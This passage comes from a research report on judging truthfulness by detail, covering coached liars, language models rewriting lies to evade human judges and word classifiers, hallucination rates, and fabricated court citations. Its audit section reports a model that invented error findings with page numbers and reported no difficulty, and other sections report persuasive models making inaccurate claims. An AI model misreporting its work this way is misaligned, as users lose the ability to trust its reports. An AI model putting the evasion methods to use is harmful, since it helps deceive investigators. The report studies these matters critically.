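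Honest people may also change details when asked to tell their story again. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner interviewed 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees twice for *Discrepancies in Autobiographical Memories* (2002). The refugees already had permission to stay in Britain, so they had little reason to lie, but discrepancies between their two accounts were common, more so in peripheral details than in central ones. An official who presses for minor details to test an applicant's honesty may therefore be collecting the details most likely to change by the next interview.

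These studies do not measure how often officials wrongly reject people for giving too little detail, and a false claimant may also give a sparse account. But a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, so a lack of detail is a poor reason to disbelieve an applicant. The guidance also allows for shame only if the official learns that shame is the reason, and someone too ashamed to describe an assault may not reveal that there was one.

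## How coached liars and language models defeat the heuristic

People who know how a judge will assess their account can change it to seem more truthful. Researchers call this a countermeasure. The obvious countermeasure to the detailedness heuristic is to add detail, but a liar has to invent it convincingly. Psychologists have tested how well people do this after some coaching, and how well a language model can do it for them.

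### Coaching people to sound truthful

The coaching experiments used Criteria-Based Content Analysis, the expert method that scores quantity of detail along with other features. In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) randomly divided 45 people into three groups. The first group watched a video of an event and described it honestly. The second received only an outline of the event and pretended to have seen the video. The third did the same as the second, but learned about the scoring method first.

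Liars who knew about the method scored significantly higher than those who did not, and about as high as the honest group. A statistical analysis of the total scores could not separate these informed liars from honest people. A British expert in the method judged most of the informed liars' accounts truthful.

The study had only 45 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a small remaining difference between informed liars and honest people. The honest group also had no coaching, which may be realistic, because liars have more reason than honest people to find out how interviewers judge credibility.

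In *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues coached honest people as well as liars. Their 180 participants were undergraduates and children aged 6 to 8, 11 to 12 and 14 to 15. The 86 honest participants played Connect 4 with an experimenter while somebody came in and wiped formulas off a blackboard. The experimenter told the 94 liars that she had wiped the board herself, and asked them to say that a visitor had done it during a game. Participants could earn money or a present by convincing an interviewer.

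About half the participants received "light" coaching. The experimenter told them that the interviewer would be more likely to believe a story with lots of detail. The others received "heavy" coaching, which also covered features such as conversation, feelings and an unexpected incident. They rehearsed their stories, and the experimenter prompted them for anything missing. She also encouraged them to admit forgetting small things and to correct their own mistakes. The youngest children learned only three features.

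| Average score | Light coaching | Heavy coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria-Based Content Analysis (0 to 15), honest | 6.5 | about 7.0 |
| Criteria-Based Content Analysis (0 to 15), lying | 5.8 | about 6.6 |
| Reality monitoring (0 to 5), honest | 3.95 | 3.60 |
| Reality monitoring (0 to 5), lying | 2.65 | 2.95 |

(The approximate figures follow from other published averages, assuming groups of equal size.)

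Heavily coached liars scored about the same on Criteria-Based Content Analysis as lightly coached honest people, much as in the 2000 experiment. Heavily coached honest people still scored a little higher than heavily coached liars, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is uncertain whether heavy coaching narrowed the gap between honest people and liars, because that change was not significant either. Heavy coaching raised scores in every age group except the youngest.

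The reality monitoring score gives points for visual details, sounds, places and times, and another point if the speaker mentions no reasoning. Heavy coaching significantly narrowed the gap between honest people's and liars' scores, from a Cohen's d of about 1.5 to 0.7. By the formula Φ(d/2), the accuracy of telling them apart by score would fall from about 77% to 64%. Heavy coaching raised liars' scores. It also lowered honest people's scores, perhaps because the advice to describe people's reactions and feelings led honest people to include more reasoning.

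Even the light coaching told participants that detail makes a story believable, and the interviewer asked everyone for as much detail as possible. Yet lightly coached liars scored well below honest people on reality monitoring. Knowing that the judge values detail is apparently not always enough, and a liar may also need practice or a talent for invention. Talent does seem to help, since the link between social skills and high scores on Criteria-Based Content Analysis appeared mainly among liars. The reality monitoring scores are weak evidence about the total amount of detail, because they mostly recorded whether each kind of detail appeared at all.

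### Giving the lie to a language model

A language model can invent details for a liar who lacks practice or talent. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested this on 505 written stories in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*. In 243 of the stories, people described a memorable event from the past six months. For the other 262, people each read a short summary of somebody else's event and invented a story about it.

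For their first study, Kleinberg and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, a language model, rewrite the invented stories in two ways. One instruction asked for a version that would seem more truthful to people. The other also explained that liars avoid details somebody could check, and asked the model to add details nobody could check. Both asked for a similar length. The researchers left the true stories unchanged.

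The judges were 981 people recruited online, who each assessed ten stories. Some rated how detailed the stories were, and others rated how truthful they seemed, both from 0 to 10. About three people rated each story in each condition, and the analysis used their average rating.

| Lies the judges read | Detail of truths | Detail of lies | Cohen's d, detail ratings | Cohen's d, unguided ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
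| Original | 6.73 | 6.23 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Rewritten to seem truthful | 6.86 | 6.55 | 0.21 | −0.25 |
| Rewritten with uncheckable details | 6.37 | 5.99 | 0.09 | −0.22 |

On the original stories, detail ratings separated truths from lies slightly, and unguided ratings did not separate them at all. The effect was much smaller than it was for the alibis in the 2023 research. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the honest writers may have forgotten details, that the summaries may have helped the liars, and that the writers had no interviewer encouraging them to say more.

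Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that rewriting lies to seem truthful made the heuristic ineffective, because detail ratings no longer showed a statistically significant difference between truths and lies. But the fall from 0.30 to 0.21 is small compared with the uncertainty. The 99% confidence intervals run from 0.07 to 0.54 for the original lies and from −0.02 to 0.44 for the rewritten ones. If rewriting had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. The heuristic also kept its advantage over unguided judgement, because unguided judges rated the rewritten lies as more truthful than the truths.

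The figures in the bottom row are inconsistent. Average detail ratings of 6.37 and 5.99 imply a d of about 0.23, not 0.09, while the published AUC of 0.47 would mean that judges tended to rate the lies as more detailed. The averages do show that asking for uncheckable details did not raise the ratings. The resulting lies scored 5.99, compared with 6.23 for the originals, although the judges who read them also rated the true stories lower. The first study is therefore poor evidence that a language model can defeat the heuristic.

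### Telling the model what the judge wants

The second study provides better evidence. A newer model, GPT-4o, rewrote each lie twice, and this time it was told how each version would be judged. It wrote one version after being told that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. It wrote the other for a classifier, a computer program that judged stories by their words, and was given the words that influenced the classifier most. Rewriting a lie to suit the cue its judge relies on is called target-aligned rewriting.

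Another 302 people rated the detail of the true stories and one of the two sets of rewritten lies. The word classifier judged the same material.

| Lies rewritten to suit | Detail of truths | Detail of lies | Cohen's d, detail ratings | Accuracy of word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who look for detail | 6.87 | 6.93 | −0.04 | 63% |
| The word classifier | 7.07 | 6.53 | 0.36 | 51% |

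The heuristic stopped working on lies the model rewrote after it was told that judges would look for detail. It worked about as well as it had on the original lies when the rewriting targeted the classifier instead. The difference between the two sets was statistically significant, and machine rewriting in general cannot explain it because the same model rewrote both sets.

The published confidence interval for the effect size (d = −0.04) runs from −0.20 to 0.27, which is not centred on −0.04. The signs may be reversed, in which case the interval should run from −0.27 to 0.20. Either way, the heuristic might have kept a small advantage that the study could not detect.

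The paper's abstract reports a second figure, −0.07, as if it also came from lies aimed at human judges, but in the tables it is the result for unguided judgements of the original stories. The abstract of the version in *Legal and Criminological Psychology* contains the same figure.

### What a fixed cut-off would do

The table shows what would probably happen if a judge called every story with a score below six a lie. The estimates use the averages and spreads of the ratings and assume the ratings follow bell curves.

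| Lies the judges read | Lies below six | Truths below six | How many times likelier a lie is to score below six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 33% | 1.4 |
| Rewritten to suit the classifier | 36% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Rewritten to suit judges who look for detail | 26% | 28% | 0.9 |

The cut-off works badly even on the original lies, over half of which score six or more. After the rewriting to suit the judges, the cut-off flags about a quarter of the lies and a slightly larger share of the truths, so a low score is then no evidence of lying. Moving the cut-off would not help much, because the truths and the lies now have nearly the same average score and spread.

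The heuristic was only about 56% accurate to begin with in this experiment (d = 0.30), so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting would eliminate a large difference, like the one in the interviews about the search for Michelle (d = 0.96). Rewriting to suit the judges lowered d by 0.40 compared with rewriting to suit the classifier. The same reduction in those interviews would leave a d of 0.56 and lower accuracy from 68% to 61%.

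A determined liar could probably do more damage than that. The model had one attempt at each story, received no feedback and had to keep to a similar length. A liar can ask for a longer story, or for several versions, and choose the most detailed. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, when OpenAI released the two used in this research.

On the other hand, the model had rewritten every lie that these judges read, and the rewritten lies were only slightly more detailed than the truths. In the earlier illustration, detail became useless as a cue once two-thirds of liars used a generator. Here, about nine in ten liars would have to use the model before the average difference in detail disappeared, if the rest stayed 0.36 standard deviations below honest people.

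All these stories were written, so they suit a liar who can prepare a statement at home, such as an insurance claim. In a live interview, the liar would have to memorise the generated story and answer questions it didn't cover. The coaching experiment suggests that people can improve a spoken lie with a few minutes' rehearsal, but Kleinberg and colleagues did not test whether people could tell a generated lie aloud.

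### More detail, or better writing?

The lies rewritten to suit the judges averaged 242 words, and the true stories averaged 360. The original lies had averaged 275 words, so the model made the lies shorter while making them seem more detailed. (The average for the true stories is puzzling, because it was 311 words in the first study and nobody had rewritten them. The lies were shorter on either figure.)

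The examples in the paper suggest that the model may have changed the style of the stories rather than packed more detail into each sentence. In one invented story, the writer's dog develops liver cancer. In the original, the dog starts "throwing up more, and losing a bit of weight". In the version rewritten for judges who look for detail, this becomes "increased vomiting and slight weight loss". Both versions include a visit to the vet, dialysis three times a week and a man called Josh. The rewritten version is more formal and reads more smoothly, but it contains almost no new facts.

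In one example from the first study, the original lie describes renting a log cabin in Italy, reading brochures and going hiking. The version with uncheckable details adds a lake in the moonlight, a drawer full of faded brochures and snacks from home. Yet the lies rewritten this way did not receive higher detail ratings than the originals.

This may be because the judges' definition of detail also covered how complete and striking a story seemed. Polished writing could seem more complete without containing more information. The lies aimed at human judges also used rarer words than the lies aimed at the classifier (d = 0.94).

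If polish accounts for part of the effect, this kind of rewriting may mislead judges less when they count details than when they rely on an overall impression. A count would also tend to favour the longer true stories. This is only a possibility, because Kleinberg and colleagues did not report counts, and a liar who knew that the judge would count could ask for more details. Still, the possibility is another reason to count details when there is a transcript.

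Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the model had changed the stories too much. They asked 244 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how realistically each story followed from the summary its author had based it on. The original lies averaged 3.89, those rewritten for human judges 3.83, and those rewritten for the classifier 3.85. A computer measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.91 for the lies rewritten for human judges and 0.95 for those rewritten for the classifier.

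These checks suggest that the model kept the main story, but they don't show that a real liar could safely use each added detail. A new detail could fit a three-sentence summary and still contradict a phone record or something the liar had told the police earlier.

The judges knew that some stories were false, but not that a language model had rewritten them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a warning might have helped. A warning would probably not make the heuristic work, because judges would still find about the same amount of detail in truths and lies. They could distrust very detailed stories, but that would penalise detailed honest ones too. To benefit from the warning, they would need to consider something other than the amount of detail.

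### When the judge is a computer

The word classifier was simple and used 321 words and short phrases, ignoring their order. Kleinberg and colleagues trained it on other stories from the same collection, and it judged 64% of the original stories correctly. A more complex classifier, based on a small language model, reached 78%.

Neither kind of rewriting in the first study affected the simple classifier. But when the rewriting targeted the words the classifier relied on, its accuracy fell to 51%. The share of lies it labelled as lies fell from 80% to 55%, while the share of true stories it labelled as lies stayed at 54%, so its labels no longer helped to tell lies from true stories.

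A lie that fools one judge may therefore fail with another. The stories that fooled people who looked for detail did not fool the simple classifier, and vice versa. An organisation could exploit this by using two unrelated methods or keeping its method secret. But liars might rewrite their accounts to suit both methods, which this research did not test.

Secrecy does little to protect the detailedness heuristic, because the rule is simple, psychologists have published it, and liars already know that a detailed story sounds honest. Some other cues remain more reliable when liars know about them, as "Checking details instead of counting them" explains.

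Rewriting a lie to fool one judge can also make it harder for another to detect. An instruction to make lies seem truthful to people, with no mention of classifiers, reduced the more complex classifier's accuracy from 78% to 71%. Later research found a much larger effect of this kind.

### Turning lies into truths, and truths into lies

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared people with a language model at the same rewriting task. They used shortened stories from the same collection and a new classifier, which was right 78% of the time. They selected 262 stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence.

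Each person rewrote one story to reverse the classifier's verdict, from lie to truth or from truth to lie. They had to preserve the meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. They had up to ten tries, and after each one they saw the classifier's new verdict and confidence. Llama 3.3, an open language model, did the same task with the same instructions. After exclusions, Pfründer and colleagues analysed 223 attempts at the task by people and 278 by the model.

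| Task | People succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People were about as good at disguising lies as they were at making true stories look false. The model was far better than people at disguising lies, and it reached its best result in an average of 2.4 attempts, compared with 4.2 for people. But it almost never made a true story look false.

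Pfründer and colleagues examined how each had changed the stories. People used fewer words about thinking and reasoning when they wanted a story to look true, and more when they wanted it to look false. Reality monitoring scores, calculated here from word categories, rose slightly in the stories people meant to look true and fell in those they meant to look false. Reality monitoring theory predicts this, so people may understand some signs of lying better than their survey answers suggest.

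The model made much the same changes whether it was told to make a story look true or false. In both cases, it used fewer words about thinking and raised the reality monitoring score. These changes led the classifier to classify stories as true, which helped the model when it was rewriting lies to look true but hindered it when it was rewriting true stories to look false.

Ordinary paraphrasing had some of the same effect. When Pfründer and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the stories, with no mention of lies or classifiers in the request, 35.4% of the lies passed as true after one attempt. That is about two-thirds of the 53.8% that passed on the first attempt when the model was told to deceive the classifier. Paraphrasing made only 0.8% of the true stories look false.

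Some of the lies might have passed as true because the researchers had chosen stories with extreme scores, which tend to become less extreme on a second measurement. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, since they chose the true stories in the same way and hardly any of those changed classification.

Pfründer and colleagues offer two explanations for the lopsided results. Making a lie look true may only require removing whatever arouses suspicion, and a thorough rewrite can do that without identifying the suspicious parts. To make a truth look false, the writer has to add signs of lying. The model may not have learned these signs, perhaps because its training treated deception as a matter of false facts rather than of how liars describe events.

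The simplest explanation may be that the model's usual style resembles what this classifier learned to call truthful. What it learned seems specific to these stories, since its accuracy was only 51% to 59% on four other collections of truths and lies, including hotel reviews and court testimony. A different classifier might have treated the same style as a sign of lying. Two other language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, also changed the classifier's confidence more for lies than for truths, though Qwen 3 was less lopsided.

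No one in this experiment judged whether the rewritten stories were honest, so the high success rate does not show what share of human judges the model would fool. The model also received repeated feedback from the classifier, which a liar could not normally get from an investigator.

The model's changes might not have impressed someone looking for concrete detail, because across both tasks its versions became less concrete and lost more references to specific times than people's versions did. The published averages imply that its higher reality monitoring scores came mainly from more emotional words and fewer words about thinking, while words about place, movement and time became less common.

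One of the original stories describes breakfast with a niece, whom the writer picked up at around 9am. A person's rewrite kept the time, and the classifier labelled it truthful at the first attempt. The model's first rewrite left out the time and added a closing remark about making lasting memories, and the classifier still labelled it a lie, though narrowly.

### Recognising a rewritten account

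A judge might instead look for traces of machine rewriting. Pfründer and colleagues trained simple programs to distinguish original stories from rewritten ones. On test stories, one program identified the language model's versions without error. The best result for people's versions was 77%. The model's versions were much harder to read and used longer words.

The perfect score came from a test on 114 texts, each either an original or a rewrite by one model following one set of instructions. Other models write differently, and a liar could ask for a plainer style or edit the result. The test also did not measure honesty, because the model had rewritten true stories as well as false ones.

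In the experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, a judge who could recognise machine writing would have caught every rewritten lie, but only because no honest writer had used a language model. In everyday life, an honest person may also use one, if only to correct their grammar. A judge who treated machine writing as a sign of lying would always mistake such a person for a liar, whereas the classifier in the 2026 study would rarely have done so, since plain paraphrasing hardly ever made a truth look false.

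## Invented detail in answers and reports written by language models

Every lie described so far began with a person who wanted to deceive someone, even when a language model rewrote it. A model can also invent details when nobody wants it to, which researchers call hallucination. Someone who asks a model for the source of a quotation may get the wrong author, title, year and page number, and then repeat them in good faith. As with false memories, a judge could rightly decide that this person is honest and still end up believing something false.

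### Why a model can be specific without knowing

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which short piece of text is likely to come next and picking one of the likelier options. It learns facts from its training text, and also the forms in which people state them. For instance, a page number tends to follow a journal's name and a year. If the training text mentioned an article often, the correct page number may be much more likely than any other. If it never mentioned the article, hundreds of numbers may be about equally likely, but the model can still pick one, and the reader sees a specific number such as "p. 214" either way.

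The effort of inventing details and the fear of being caught can make human liars say less, but they do not make a language model write less. Producing an invented page number takes a model no more work than producing a real one.

The way developers test models may also encourage guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most tests reward guessing over declining to answer, which reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and loses nothing if it is wrong.

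In its own test, Artificial Analysis (2025) gives a point for each right answer and takes one away for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.5. When p is 0.1, a guess loses 0.8 of a point on average.

### How often models answer without knowing

The test asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. Besides the score, Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

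**incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)**

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

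These rates give likelihood ratios that compare right answers with failures rather than truths with lies. A model that gets a question right has, by definition, given a full answer. Astra also gives a full answer in 59% of its failures, so the likelihood ratio of a full answer is 1/0.59, or about 1.7. Argon does so in only 4% of its failures, which makes its ratio 1/0.04, or about 25. A full answer is therefore strong evidence of a right answer when it comes from Argon but weak evidence when it comes from Astra, even though the wording of the two answers may not show the difference.

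The odds that an answer is right also depend on how many questions the model can answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the test, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is around 57% of the questions it failed to get right, a rate close to Astra's. Even so, about 87% of its full answers were right. A model with the same percentage of correct answers but Argon's rate would give only about one wrong answer per 100 questions, and 99% of its full answers would be right.

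A low rate does not make a model reliable if it can answer few of the questions. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, had a rate of 8%. If a model with that rate could answer only 5% of the questions, it would give about eight wrong answers for every five right ones.

Rates also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but this may not be a real increase, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Someone who learned to trust or distrust specific answers from one model could easily be wrong about the next.

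### An audit with invented findings

The test questions have short answers. A long report gives a model many more opportunities to invent details, as Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) found in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted three errors in each of 150 published papers on medicine and supply chains: a spelling mistake, a change that reversed the meaning of a claim (such as "deteriorations" for "improvements"), and an absurdity (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro, an earlier Google model, to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

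| Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10, in batches of three and seven | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in batches of eight | 144 | 4 (3%) |

In the batches of eight, the model found only four of the 144 planted errors but reported no difficulty. It returned a full set of findings, including "telepathic squirrel", "quantum-powered toaster" and "flying pancake", none of which appear in the papers. Each invented error came with a page number, the supposed original wording and an explanation, in the same table format as the genuine findings from the smaller batches.

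A page number and a quotation from a human auditor would be good evidence that somebody had opened the document, but here they were no evidence at all. Searching the papers for the quoted words would have exposed the inventions. The section "Checking details instead of counting them" considers how much work such checking takes.

Parekh and colleagues describe the result as a collapse under a larger workload, but they acknowledge another explanation. They gave the model web addresses instead of the papers' text, so it may have failed to open the papers. Their figures make this seem likely. The model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and no more than two of 24 in any batch of eight. One extra paper is unlikely to make so much difference. The model also found only two of the 48 absurd phrases in the batches of eight, although 29 of them were "dolphin choir", which it had spotted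 in six of eight papers in the earlier tests.

The model may have had fragments of some papers. In one, it located the planted phrase correctly but reported it as "disco dance" instead of "volcano dance". The user still received a finished report on papers that the model had probably not read.

Parekh and colleagues ran each test once, on the free version of one model, so the 3% does not show how well models audit documents in general. The smaller batches may better show what that model could do with text it had actually opened. In those, it found nine of 12 absurd phrases, but only six of 12 spelling mistakes and six of 12 reversed claims. For one paper it reported six errors, none of them planted. These could be real flaws in the original, since nobody with the relevant expertise checked them.

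### Court cases that do not exist

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, attorneys submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, which led to sanctions of more than $110,000.

A legal citation is highly specific, typically naming the parties, the court, the year, and the volume and page where the decision begins. A lawyer can copy these details from the decision, but a language model can produce similar ones by imitating the form of other citations. A complete citation can therefore look like proof that somebody has read the case even when nobody has.

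The tracker counts only the inventions that somebody noticed, so the rise could reflect more checking as well as more use of AI. Courts are probably better than most places at catching them, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each case, while the reader of an ordinary business report may not.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can tell when a model's answer is wrong. They showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The questions were hard, and the three models, all now old, got between 50% and 63% of them right.

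Steyvers and colleagues also extracted the probability each model computed for its answer. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, was 0.75 to 0.78 for these probabilities but only 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the explanations. The probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

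In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none.

The extra confidence was unjustified, because longer explanations made people trust right and wrong answers alike. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference by about four to one.

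Readers were much less confident in answers worded with "I am not sure" than in those worded with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's calculated probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A plain statement of doubt may therefore help a reader more than another paragraph of reasons, provided that the doubt reflects the model's calculated probability.

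### Separating length from detail

A longer explanation usually makes more claims, so the experiment cannot show whether readers responded to length or content. Research on political persuasion comes closer to separating the two.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK chatted with language models that tried to change their views on political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved participants' agreement with a statement by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Across the instructions, conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

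Telling the models to use facts made them less accurate. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two at most to more than nine.

False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, persuasion did not significantly increase. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

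In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of models and people, including champion debaters. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and their messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the team made a model write at about the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

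Limiting the model changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so this comparison cannot separate their effects either. In a statistical analysis that included both the number of words and the number of claims, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. This suggests that specific claims matter beyond the length they add, but it isn't proof, because nobody varied the number of claims while keeping the length fixed.

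Coaching the debaters partly tested whether making more claims is more persuasive. It led them to make 54% more claims, but they became only one point more persuasive, which was not statistically significant. However, the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation, and the 2025 study associated each extra claim with 0.3 points of persuasion. The expected gain was therefore about half a point, too little for this experiment to detect.

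The people being persuaded were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Their feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The experiments suggest that readers credit a model for the amount of information it gives but cannot tell how much of it is true. However, changing a political opinion is different from believing an account of an event. The models' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

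Detail is only one of the qualities that make an answer convincing. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), models rated how firmly they could defend their own deceptive answers. People then compared pairs of these answers without seeing the ratings, and in 78% of comparisons they said they would be more likely to follow the higher-rated one. The rating was meant to reflect how coherent and persuasive an answer was, so an answer may have scored highly without containing more detail.

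### When a language model is the judge

Some organisations now use language models to review documents and check claims. A model can compare far more text than a person can, but invented evidence may mislead it just as easily.

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. The claims ranged from obvious falsehoods to subtle distortions. GPT-4.1 then made up supporting evidence, such as expert statements and leaked reports, and criticised and rewrote it over several rounds to remove anything that contradicted well-known facts. The models under test rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows the average ratings from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

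| Evidence supplied with the false claim | Obvious falsehoods | Subtle distortions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Fabricated by an earlier method | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| Fabricated, after one round of rewriting | 2.39 | 3.57 |
| Fabricated, after three rounds | 2.86 | 3.91 |

Across the models, the rewritten evidence raised belief in false claims by 93% on average. In 29% of cases, it also led the models to replace cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier advice, such as acting immediately.

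Fabricated evidence did not always persuade the models. GPT-5 believed the subtle distortions slightly less when they came with evidence from the earlier method. Rewriting the evidence made it more persuasive, but it changed consistency, tone and plausibility as well as detail, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from detail. The models' response may still have been reasonable. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and a judge who cannot check evidence that seems sound may be right to give it some weight.

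Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by first having another model consider whether someone might have written the evidence to deceive, and then issue a warning. This warning may also make a judge distrust genuine evidence.

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*. They gave three models false statements, either alone or with a few words attributing them to a source, such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that". The attribution adds little length, so this comes closer to testing a single specific detail.

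| Model | No source | Source chosen at random | Source that fits the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 64% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| Falcon-7B | 62% | 78% | 71% |

The percentages are the share of responses that GPT-4.1 judged to contain a hallucination. At face value, naming a source made GPT-4o-mini more than twice as likely to go along with a false statement or add false material of its own. Surprisingly, randomly chosen sources had the largest effect, even though they could be irrelevant to the claim, such as a medical journal cited for a statement about a pop group.

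The scoring may explain this. Mao and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to assess the claim and not the citation, because it could not look sources up. But GPT-4.1 sometimes marked a response as a hallucination because the citation was implausible. Random sources are more often implausible, so they could have raised the hallucination count even if the responses were otherwise no worse. The true effect may therefore be smaller than the table shows. The three models tested were also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and were asked to respond to statements, not to judge them formally.

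GPT-4.1 also made the opposite error, accepting false responses as accurate. One response repeated the false statement that the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, play only in California, and attributed it to a *Wall Street Journal* report that did not exist. GPT-4.1 rated the response accurate on the grounds that the team plays its home games there.

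## Checking details instead of counting them

When anyone can produce a detailed account in seconds, a judge can learn very little about its truth from the amount of detail. The details may still be useful, because other people can confirm or deny some of them. For example, if a speaker describes meeting Ana at the station one afternoon, but she was at home, the vividness of the description no longer matters.

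### Asking for details that someone can check

The Verifiability Approach is a lie detection method based on the liars' dilemma, the conflict between wanting to sound detailed and wanting to avoid discovery. The interviewer says that someone may check the account, explains what kinds of detail would help and asks the speaker to describe everything they did. A coder then counts the verifiable details.

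The coding rules in *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) count a detail as verifiable if it is part of something the speaker did with an identifiable person, something such a person witnessed, or something that left a record, such as a card payment or camera footage. One speaker's account of ordering a sandwich in a cafeteria was verifiable because the place and time were enough to identify the person behind the counter. In a contrasting example, someone alone in a park drops a cigarette on the wet grass when a rabbit runs past. The story is vivid and includes a complication, since this was the last cigarette in the packet, but nobody could check any of it.

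Some verifiable details are easier to check than others. Naming Ana commits a speaker to a particular witness, but a speaker who mentions only "a friend" can decide later who that was. Nahari and Nisin expected liars to prefer the vaguer version but had not yet tested this.

*The Verifiability Approach* (Palena and Caso, 2021) combined 20 studies with 1,532 participants. Honest people gave more verifiable details than liars (Hedges' g = 0.42), and verifiable details made up a larger share of their details (g = 0.49). Liars did not reliably give more unverifiable details. Hedges' g is close to Cohen's d, so the formula Φ(d/2) can be used to convert 0.42 to an accuracy of about 58%. Counting only the verifiable details therefore seems to be no more accurate than counting all of them.

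Most tests of honesty get worse when liars know how they work, but checking details seems to get better. According to Vrij and colleagues, asking for checkable details leads honest people to add more of them than liars do, which widens the gap between the two groups. An honest person may not have thought to mention a card payment until asked, while a liar may have no payment to mention. Palena and Caso also found that the size of the difference between honest people and liars depended on whether interviewers had made this request.

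The evidence for large effects comes mainly from the method's three creators. A 2020 review found 13 published reports, and at least one of the three had co-written each of them. Verschuere and colleagues therefore repeated part of a 2014 experiment independently, with 72 people. All of them claimed to have spent 15 minutes on ordinary campus activities, but 34 had actually stolen an exam paper. As in the original experiment, the researchers told everyone that the interviewer would check the details.

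| | 2014 experiment | 2021 replication |
|---|---|---|
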